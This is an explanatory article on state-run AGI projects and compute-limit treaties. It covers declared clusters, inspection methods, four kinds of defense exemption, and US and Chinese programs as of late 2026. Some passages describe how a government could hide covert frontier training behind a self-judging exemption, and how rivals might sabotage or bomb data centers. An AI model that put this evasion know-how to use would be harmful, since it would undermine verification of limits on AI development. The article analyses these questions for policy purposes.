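# State-run AGI projects and defense exemptions from AI compute limits

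## What are compute limits, declared clusters and defense exemptions?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Private companies are trying to build it. Some officials and writers want a government to build it instead, through a state-run AGI project, which is a program that the government owns, directs or mainly funds, even if contractors do the work. Others want no government or company to build AGI, largely because they fear it could be followed by superintelligence, AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. One way to prevent AGI from being built is a compute limit, a rule that forbids training runs above a set amount of computation or clusters of chips above a set size.

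A government with its own AGI project might also sign a treaty that limits compute. Because governments are reluctant to let foreigners look into their military affairs, it might ask for a defense exemption, a clause that frees military, intelligence or national-security activity from some or all of a rule's duties. If the AGI project belonged to the defense ministry, the clause might cover it too. How much that matters depends on which duties the clause removes, and therefore on what the limit would count and how anyone would check it.

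### Training runs and the chips they need

A current AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. A computer sets the weights during a training run. It gives the model an example, such as most of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training use other material, such as problems with checkable answers, but the computer is still doing arithmetic.

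The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, which produced the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5 followed by 26 zeros. A frontier training run is one about as large as those behind the most capable models of its time. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but a limit written in FLOP stays the same until someone amends it.

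This work requires many chips. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would need about 8,000 years for a run the size of Grok 4's, even at its top speed of just under 2,000 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months. Finishing in that time would take more than 10,000 H100s working together at top speed, and in practice they run slower. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for about 33%, and better chips for the remaining 27%.

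A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one job. When chips train a model together, they split the work and must keep combining their corrections to the weights. This requires very fast links between them, so ten thousand chips in ten thousand different offices would not be enough.

Clusters contain different makes of chip, so a treaty would need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The choice of 8-bit operations affects the result, because chips differ in how much speed they gain from working with shorter,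 less precise numbers. If negotiators left the precision open, they would soon be arguing about how large each other's clusters were.

The largest sites now hold far more than 10,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus data center held 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, and that the record capacity for a single site had been doubling every seven months. It also warns against treating a data center as a cluster, because one site may run many separate jobs and one cluster may in principle span several sites, though developers have so far shown this only below frontier scale. Nor can the use of the chips be inferred from their number. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, or it could train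 nothing and use all its capacity for inference, which means running existing models.

### Why compute could be the object of a treaty

Training takes data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms can be copied and sent across a border quickly, but compute requires physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, bases its case for governing compute on this difference. Compute is detectable because advanced training takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, excludable because suppliers can sell chips to one buyer and refuse another, and quantifiable because chips can be counted and their use measured. All of this is easier because very few firms can make the chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them.

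GovAI goes further and argues that nobody can acquire or use so many chips without being noticed. That is convincing for a start-up but less so for a government, which may have ordinary military reasons for a large order and a legal right to keep the details secret.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, which is what people fear. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held for five years, a training run at the limit would reach a level of capability that had required about 240 times as much computation at the start. A compute limit alone would therefore only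 delay advances in capability, and for an uncertain length of time. To address this, the draft treaty would also restrict some research on algorithms.

### A limit, a declaration, and checks on use

The parties to such a treaty would first have to agree on a limit for training compute. Scher and colleagues propose banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and monitoring medium-sized runs below that. The limit could be much higher, and the rest of the treaty would look much the same.

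Next, the parties have to know where the chips are. The simplest method is for each owner to report them. A declared cluster is one whose owner has reported its existence and location under the agreement. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary reports would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They propose that the parties search for existing chips by other means too, and track new ones from the factory. They also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the world's stock, which matters a good deal for exemptions. A register that covered 99% of all chips could still miss enough for a forbidden run.

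Finally, verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement, includes checks on what the declared chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the data center keeps a register of every job its chips perform. Inspectors test the register, for instance by re-running some of the jobs in a facility that both sides trust. If the register holds up, the owner can argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. In another method, inspectors would cap the flow of data in and out of each small group of chips. The cap would let each group answer users' questions but make it very inefficient for many groups to train a model together.

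Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart survey need years of development. Scher and Thiergart are still fairly hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can already enter a site, count the chips and install cameras. This is a reasonable answer for a commercial data center, but access is what a government is least likely to grant at a military site. A defense exemption would therefore tend to remove the one method that already works.

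### No compute limit is in force

As of early December 2026, no compute-limit treaty is in force, and none looks close. In September, President Trump rejected an AI slowdown, saying the United States must stay ahead of China, as Hsiao reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026). The executive who had proposed slower development conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. Two weeks later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described the United States as opposed to global controls and China as not opposed to international oversight within the United Nations.

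*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments' September summit in Washington produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for a dialogue on AI. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent mentioned no cap on the size of the models that either side may train, and he added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

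OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on common capability limits and not exceed them until they can better understand and monitor their systems. These limits would be voluntary and would bind companies, not defense ministries. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports the idea but thinks it will fail without a global agreement. Fauchet adds that it is still undecided what the limits are, how to measure and enforce them, and whether companies, governments or an independent body should monitor compliance. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Any defense exemption from a compute treaty therefore exists only in drafts and proposals for now.

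### Four different exemptions

Exempting the military can mean at least four things. In a hypothetical example, the country of Norland has signed a treaty that limits the compute used in a training run, requires members to declare their clusters, and provides for checks on how the clusters are used. Norland's defense ministry runs a data center, Site K, with 100,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster. On most days the ministry uses it to analyze satellite images, but it is large enough for a training run well above the limit.

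| Site K is exempt from | May it lawfully exceed the limit? | Does the treaty tell other states that it exists? | Can inspectors count its chips? | Can they check what it runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the limit itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| declaration | No | No | No | No |
| inspection | No | Yes | No | No |
| disclosure of use | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An exemption from the limit is the most permissive of these but also the most transparent. Norland could train an AGI at Site K without breaking the treaty, while foreign inspectors in the machine hall recorded the size of the run. The other parties would at least know what was happening, and could respond or leave the treaty.

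If Site K is exempt from declaration, the limit still formally applies to it. A run above the limit would be covert training, meaning a training run hidden from the other parties to an agreement that forbids or limits it. But inspectors are not told where the site is, so other states must rely on their own intelligence services to learn about it. If they find it, its absence from Norland's list does not prove a violation, because Norland was allowed to leave it off.

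Suppose instead that Norland declares Site K but need not admit inspectors. The other states know the site's location but have only Norland's figure for its capacity. They can photograph the roof, but they can't establish that the building holds 100,000 H100-equivalents rather than 300,000, or that it is used to process satellite images.

An exemption from disclosure lets inspectors in but keeps the register of jobs closed. They can count the chips, seal the doors and confirm with cameras that nothing leaves. The chip count lets them calculate the most computation the site could do in a year. For a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, that maximum is far too high to be reassuring, but for a small site it might be low enough to settle the matter. The cap on cabling could also help, since Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could apply it with physical access and without seeing any code. The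 disclosure exemption is the only one of the four clauses that gives inspectors solid evidence while letting the ministry keep its secrets.

If Norland does not have to declare a site, that site is in practice also exempt from inspection and disclosure, whatever the treaty says about them. But a site exempt from disclosure may still have to be declared and opened to inspectors. A drafter can grant all four exemptions at once by writing that the agreement does not apply to national defense.

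Under a self-judging exemption, only the state using it decides whether its work counts as defense. Norland could move its AGI project from a civilian ministry to Site K, or hire a private laboratory under a defense contract, and declare the work military. That might be true, since an AI that matched people at nearly all cognitive tasks would have obvious military uses.

There is a serious case for some protection of this kind, because armed forces have uses for AI chips unrelated to AGI and, as Scher and colleagues accept, verification risks leaking sensitive information. They also name covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one of the two main threats to their treaty, along with countries that never join. They think that large secret state-run facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, in 2025, but that governments may build them as they come to see what superintelligence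 would mean for their power. The governments that would ask for the exemption are therefore among the actors that most need monitoring under the treaty. If a government can place its own project in the exempt category, the limit may not constrain that project at all.

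## Who has called for a state-run AGI project, and on what grounds?

The best-known official call for a state-run AGI project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. On November 19, 2024, it asked Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret US Army program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People have since used the comparison to urge a government AGI project or only to predict one.

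### The 2024 recommendation

Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The Commission can hold hearings and make recommendations, but it cannot start a program or give orders to an agency. All 12 members voted for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) after six public hearings with 59 witnesses. The Commission singled out ten of the report's 32 recommendations as the most important and listed the AGI program first.

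The Commission asked for two measures. One was to give the executive branch broad authority, and money, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Congress usually grants money a year at a time, but a company that spends several years building a data center wants to know that the government will still be paying at the end. This would count as a state-run AGI project even though private companies would do much of the work.

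The other measure was a "DX rating" from the secretary of defense for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can make a company fill certain orders ahead of others. These orders are rated either DO or DX. DO-rated orders go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX-rated orders go ahead of both. The Defense Department keeps the DX rating for a few programs of the highest urgency. In 2007, for instance, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave it to the program for mine-resistant trucks, which troops in Iraq needed because of roadside bombs.

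Suppose a company can deliver 10,000 AI servers a month and has promised them all to a cloud provider. If the government places a DX-rated order for 8,000, the cloud provider gets 2,000 that month and waits for the rest. The server company must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the government's order gets priority for power supplies and cables too. The rating provides no funding. It does not directly bind the chip factories in Taiwan, but it would apply to the American firms that design AI chips and build data centers around them.

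The Act might even let a president take control of so much computing power that nobody outside the government's project could carry out a frontier training run, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. That would come close to nationalizing the AI companies without formally doing so. She adds that people dispute whether a president could do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

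A DX rating would also label the project as defense work from its first purchase order. If the United States later signed a compute treaty that exempted defense work, officials would already have the paperwork to claim the exemption.

The Commission gave no budget or timetable for the program and did not say which agency should run it. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported for Reuters that it stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategies. The recommendation also doesn't specify whether the work should be secret or how anyone would control the AGI once it existed. It doesn't mention arms control, so it is unclear whether the Commission would have wanted the program to continue under a treaty, to stop for one, or to prevent one.

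Even the goal is unclear. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part describes AGI, but the second is closer to superintelligence. (USCC's *Recommendations*, the online list, has "usurp" instead of "surpass", presumably by mistake.) The difference matters for a program whose purpose is to reach a set goal. Its managers could declare success with a system that matched an ordinary professional, or keep going until they had something much more dangerous.

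### What became of the recommendation

As of early December 2026, Congress had not created or funded a program like the one the Commission described.

The Commission seems to have dropped its call for an AGI project too. Its top recommendation in 2025, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, was a new federal body to bring together the agencies that handle export controls and sanctions. The published technology items in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) cover subjects such as biotechnology, chip exports and quantum computing, and do not renew the call. However, one item, on competition with China in advanced technology, appears only in a classified annex, so outsiders can't rule out that the Commission repeated the call there.

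That year the Commission also asked Congress for a "Quantum First" goal, to be met by 2030. For that recommendation, it presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. It warned that coming second might have irreversible consequences. Advocates of a state-run AGI project usually argue in much the same terms.

The Commission also recommended in 2025 that export-controlled chips be required to carry tracking technology, in order to catch smugglers. The same technology could help verify a compute treaty, but only if it also covered America's own chips, including those at its military sites.

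USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, includes a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, describes several of the 30 recommendations, including two that directly concern AI. The Commission wants independent security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, for certain sensitive purposes, and wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to prove that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary doesn't mention an AGI project.

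In August, Vice Chair Michael Kuiken had told Reuters that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). Kuiken and the current chair, Randall Schriver, were both commissioners in 2024 and voted for that year's report, so new leadership does not explain the change. The Commission has not renounced the idea, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI. As far as the public record shows, the call has lapsed, and the Commission has not explained why.

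The Manhattan Project comparison has lasted better than the proposal that the government build AGI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recalls that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Wright was describing the race as a whole, which is much weaker than proposing a government project.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Five months before the Commission's 2024 report, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

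Aschenbrenner presents a state-run AGI project mainly as a forecast. He thinks that once officials understand what AI can do, they will not leave superintelligence to a start-up, just as they would not have left the atomic bomb to one. The project need not involve formal nationalization. He imagines companies joining more or less voluntarily, under contracts like those the Pentagon has with aircraft makers, while a core team of researchers moves to a secure site.

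Aschenbrenner also argues that a government project would be better than the alternatives. This claim needs different evidence from his forecast that such a project is inevitable. The forecast depends on how officials will behave when they are frightened, and it could come true even if the project were a terrible idea. The recommendation depends on whether the project would go well, which he says is not inevitable.

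One of Aschenbrenner's reasons is the risk of theft. A spy who copies the file containing a trained model's weights gets the result of an enormous training run almost for free. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company can keep such a file from a determined foreign intelligence service, whereas a government can vet staff, isolate buildings and imprison people who leak. A RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse supports part of this argument. It found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. However, a government could help protect a private laboratory without running it.

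The military stakes matter more to Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expects superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AI systems able to do AI research would speed it up. Superintelligence would compress decades of weapons progress into a few years. A country with a lead of a year or two might be able to disarm its rivals, perhaps even nuclear-armed ones. If officials came to believe this, they would be very unlikely to treat the technology as an ordinary commercial product.

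Aschenbrenner's other main reason is the chain of command. He would rather leave decisions about how a superintelligence is used to an elected government, constrained by courts, Congress and military law, than to a chief executive. Gibbons shares the worry about executives, who make decisions about releasing AI models that could eventually harm millions of people. But her comparison with nuclear weapons also gives a reason to doubt that government control would solve the problem, because the US president alone can order a nuclear launch. Most Americans dislike that arrangement, and some members of Congress have tried to limit it. Moving AGI into the government could just replace one person's judgment with another's, unless Congress built in checks from the start.

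Aschenbrenner discusses treaties, which the Commission's recommendation does not. He thinks an early agreement to limit AI would be unstable, because either side could gain a decisive lead by breaking it and would fear that the other was about to. He wants the United States and its allies to win the AGI race first, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agree not to build dangerous systems. A government that accepted this argument would have little reason to put its own project under a compute limit, and if it had to sign one for diplomatic reasons, it would want that project exempted.

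### Is China racing to build AGI?

When the Commission's report came out, Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The report, almost 800 pages long, offered no real evidence for this. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, in passages that recommend that the United States race to build it. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's description of the two countries as "neck and neck", but that description covers emerging technologies in general, and which country leads depends on the technology.

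In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The same plan aimed for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. That target is ambitious for an industry, but a government that expected to automate most intellectual work would probably have set a higher one.

More recent evidence also suggests that China is not pursuing a crash program. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along other lines of progress because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy priorities. In its March working paper, the USCC emphasized the data that China gains by using open models in its factories, and argued that this advantage depends less and less on having the best chips. By November 2026, the Commission was calling China's shortfall in computing power "substantial", according to *US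 commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026).

Defenders of the 2024 recommendation can reasonably reply that the Commission received classified briefings and may know things it could not publish. They can also point out that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek openly say they want to build AGI, and that a government that is not racing now could start at any time. The compute gap exists largely because of American export controls, which China is trying to evade. In November 2026 a House committee reported that the American and Chinese governments both treat AI leadership as a national security priority and that Beijing wants to control the whole chain of AI technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026).

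All this is good evidence of fierce competition over AI and chips. But the case for a crash program depends on the Chinese government trying to reach AGI before anyone else, and the evidence for that is much weaker. China might have a secret project, but the Commission didn't show that it did. The United States has overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have only four intercontinental missiles in place when the United States had dozens.

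### Would a race defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race are also the best reasons not to run it, an objection that would hold even if China were racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States builds it. A hurried project also has less time to learn how to control what it builds. If the project succeeds, the officials in charge of it hold enough power to threaten democracy at home. All three dangers grow with the power that superintelligence would provide.

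Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will. In an invented example, a government values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both countries at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above two-thirds. Inspections could raise a government's confidence above that level, and a rival's closed military data centers could lower it.

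The argument is weakest in the value it assigns to racing alone. A government that was sure it could control a superintelligence, and that its rival would not attack in time, might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. Racing would then be worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* for restraint at any probability, so no amount of inspection would make restraint the better choice. Aschenbrenner's view is much closer to this second set of numbers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the winner could control the superintelligence it had built and whether the loser would attack in time.

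Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argue that a state would try to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), their paper, calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government crash project would be an obvious target, because it would be huge and its stated purpose would be to gain a lasting advantage over the states watching it.

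There are several reasons to doubt that the threat would work as intended. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so a rival might hesitate until it was too late. Sabotage might only delay the project, and its managers could move it to a better-protected site, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner recommends anyway. The rival would also have to know that the project existed and how advanced it was. A private company close to building superintelligence would give China much the same motive to attack, so this is partly an objection to anyone building it. Still, a state that announces a race makes it harder for its rivals to believe that the work is commercial or defensive.

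Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison itself, which she thinks is misdirecting AI policy. A nuclear weapon does its harm directly when someone launches it, but much of the harm from AI could come from malicious people using models that a company has already released, a risk with no nuclear equivalent. A project to build AGI first would not protect anyone from models that were already public. Gibbons also wants the US government to have time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a race would leave it less time.

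People who use the Manhattan Project as a model tend to adopt its secrecy and single-minded goal, even when they mean the analogy loosely, and these features would cause the most trouble for a treaty. A supporter could fairly answer that the analogy is only meant to convey the scale of the effort and the idea that the government should be in charge, and that a government project could at least keep its own most dangerous models off the market.

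### A project that could still stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized US project would be a good idea. Her paper is about how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, and it draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. One of her main recommendations is that the project's leaders should be ready to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if they find compelling evidence that nobody can do it safely.

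To achieve this, she proposes that a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, should have to approve the training of new models. Both senior leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause. Teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities, and whenever "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set factor. AI companies already use growth in effective compute to trigger their own safety tests. When she wrote, the threshold was a twofold increase at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind.

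She proposes a division to track rival countries' progress and prepare for crises, including threats of military action and the theft of the project's model weights. A separate team would develop ways to verify an international agreement limiting AI, possibly through controls built into chips, and would work with other countries on common standards.

A government that followed this advice would be racing toward AGI while funding the tools that could one day enforce a limit on it. The verification team could easily become a token effort, since it would answer to leaders whose main job was to win. But the plan has a practical advantage, because the project would already be recording how much compute each model had used, and inspectors would want much the same information. If the board ever decided to stop and offer China a treaty, it would have to prove that the project's own clusters had stopped,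 which it could not do if a defense exemption kept every inspector out.

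## Does any government run such a project today?

As of early December 2026, no government has announced a state-run AGI project, and there is no good public evidence of a secret one. But governments own some large AI machines, fund many of the companies that train models, and can put heavy pressure on the rest. A program's stated purpose is weak evidence because officials can describe it however they like. It is more useful to ask who owns the chips, who directs the work, whether anyone is training frontier models, and what is secret.

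| Program | Who owns the chips? | Who directs the work? | Does it train frontier models? | What is secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US), AI for science | Government laboratories and cloud companies | The Energy Department | None known | Some data and security work |
| Super Intelligence Force (US), a policy task force | It has no known chips | The director of national intelligence | No | Unclear |
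| National security agencies' own AI (US) | Agencies and contractors | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies | None known | A great deal |
| State-backed AI developers (China) | Mostly companies, some with subsidized computing | Company managers, with some rights for state investors | Some come close | Any military work |
| Lithography project (China) | It builds machines for making chips | The state, with Huawei coordinating | No | Nearly everything, until Reuters reported on it |

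### The Genesis Mission

The program that sounds most like a state-run AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025, a year after the USCC's recommendation. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but it never mentions AGI. It aims to apply AI to scientific problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

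The government directs the work. The energy secretary is responsible for it, the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies, and Darío Gil, an undersecretary at the Energy Department, leads the mission. The order requires the department to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and datasets in one platform that can support large-scale model training. That wording would cover a frontier training run, but the models it calls for are specific to individual sciences.

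So far the Department of Energy has mostly built on models from industry. Its *Models Team Fact Sheet* describes staff from all 17 national laboratories assembling a shared library of models, starting from industry's advances. In August the Department of Energy (2026) also invited companies and universities to contribute to a family of open-weight models for science. The first industry partner was Arcee AI. Gil describes one of these models, Genesis-Science-1, as trained on the real work of the national laboratories, and the plan is to release its weights with a technical report. A government that wanted to keep an AGI to itself would not publish its weights, although it could publish a modest model and keep a better one private.

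The funding is also evidence against a crash program. The order came with no funding of its own, and Gil has denied reports that his office diverts other research funds to the mission. Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). A compute credit lets researchers use a company's chips without paying, so for this part of the mission the companies own the hardware and bear the cost. The USCC had wanted the government to pay the companies. The $2.4 billion is also small by industry standards, since the large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

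The mission also spreads its effort widely, with 297 projects in its first-year cohort, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In late September, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence, so the phrase in an American government document is now almost no evidence of how capable a system is.

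On the definition used here, the Genesis Mission is a state-run AI program but not a state-run AGI project, because its purpose is not to build AGI. A president could change that purpose with another order.

### How large are the Energy Department's machines?

Changing the purpose would matter only if the Department of Energy had enough chips. In October 2025 it announced two machines, Equinox and Solstice, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. According to *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000, which would make Solstice the largest AI supercomputer at any of the department's laboratories.

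At 8-bit precision a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Solstice would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a third of Epoch AI's May estimate for Meta's Prometheus site. If the chips averaged 40% of their top speed, a reasonable figure for a large run, Solstice could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month. Equinox would need nearly ten months, slightly longer than the nine months Epoch AI considers economic. But Equinox could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit Scher and colleagues propose in about 14 hours.

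These figures depend on how operations are counted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives the two machines a combined speed of up to 2,200 exaFLOPS, or ten times an H100's 8-bit speed per chip. That number evidently counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chips can skip many calculations involving zeros. Counted that way, the two machines would hold more than a million H100-equivalents, instead of about 275,000.

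It is unclear how much of this hardware exists. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, but there is no clear public confirmation that it was. Solstice looks further off. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Argonne was still asking companies for advice on a 100,000-chip center, with Nvidia as an anchor partner and private investors providing most of the money. This is probably Solstice, since the laboratory, partner and number of chips match. If it is, Argonne was still working out the plan nine months after the announcement, and private investors may end up owning much of the government's largest AI computer.

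The Energy Department is also responsible for America's nuclear weapons, through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In July 2026 the NNSA (2026) described plans for two more supercomputers, called Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them with a newer generation of Nvidia chips. The Genesis order includes national security sites among the resources that the Genesis Mission can use. A treaty that exempted defense computing would therefore have to separate the department's defense computing from the rest of its computing, and the department would presumably want to decide what counted as defense.

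### The military and intelligence agencies

The work of the American national security agencies is a stronger candidate for a future AGI project. Trump set the rules for that work in a memorandum he signed on June 5, 2026 (CFR, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has agencies adapt commercial or open-source AI by default, but lets them develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Trump also gave officials 90 days to produce a plan for enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities that could support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". A classified annex was due by the same deadline, in early September. The energy secretary must use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security missions.

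None of this is an order to build AGI. "Operating at scale" suggests running models more than training them, and the agencies can build the facilities only if Congress provides the money. But the memorandum already permits in-house AI development, includes a plan for secure computing and has a classified part. A president who decided on a secret AGI project would need many more chips, but could begin it with few new legal instruments.

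### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, it is a policy task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes its job as coordinating federal policy and consulting groups ranging from AI companies to religious organizations.

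Riley (2026) reported in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* that the force's vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel chief and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Under the charter, they are to plan for threats that AI makes possible while avoiding too much regulation. They must also report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles security breaches.

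The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days started then, the deadline is February 12, 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk, including the control of models, and did not discuss new laws or rules. One vice chair, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, will build a system for AI companies to report incidents such as hacks. The task force has no known chips or researchers, and nobody has reported that it trains models.

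The task force is not a development project, but it could influence a later decision to start an AGI project. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and will advise the president on what the government should do about AI. He said in October that "the risk of not being first is high", and he has rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development. The reporting system could also give the Pentagon a good view of what happens inside private laboratories.

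### China's state programs

The Chinese state is more deeply involved in the AI industry than the US government is, but much of that involvement looks like industrial policy. In 2022 the central government approved a network of eight national computing hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheaper land and power, under a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". State telecom companies, local governments and private firms have all built data centers there. The hubs' large combined capacity does not imply that they contain one large cluster, and most of these sites serve ordinary customers.

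The Chinese state also invests in the developers. Among Chinese AI firms that raised venture capital from both government and private investors, the government invested first in 71% of cases, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Government investors often get some rights over company decisions, but a board vote gives them much less control than choosing what the company's researchers train next.

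After a seven-month investigation that began in April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China concluded that leading Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. The chairmen wrote that these developers increasingly answer to Beijing. The subsidies support part of that claim, but a government can pay for much of a company's computing without deciding how the company uses it.

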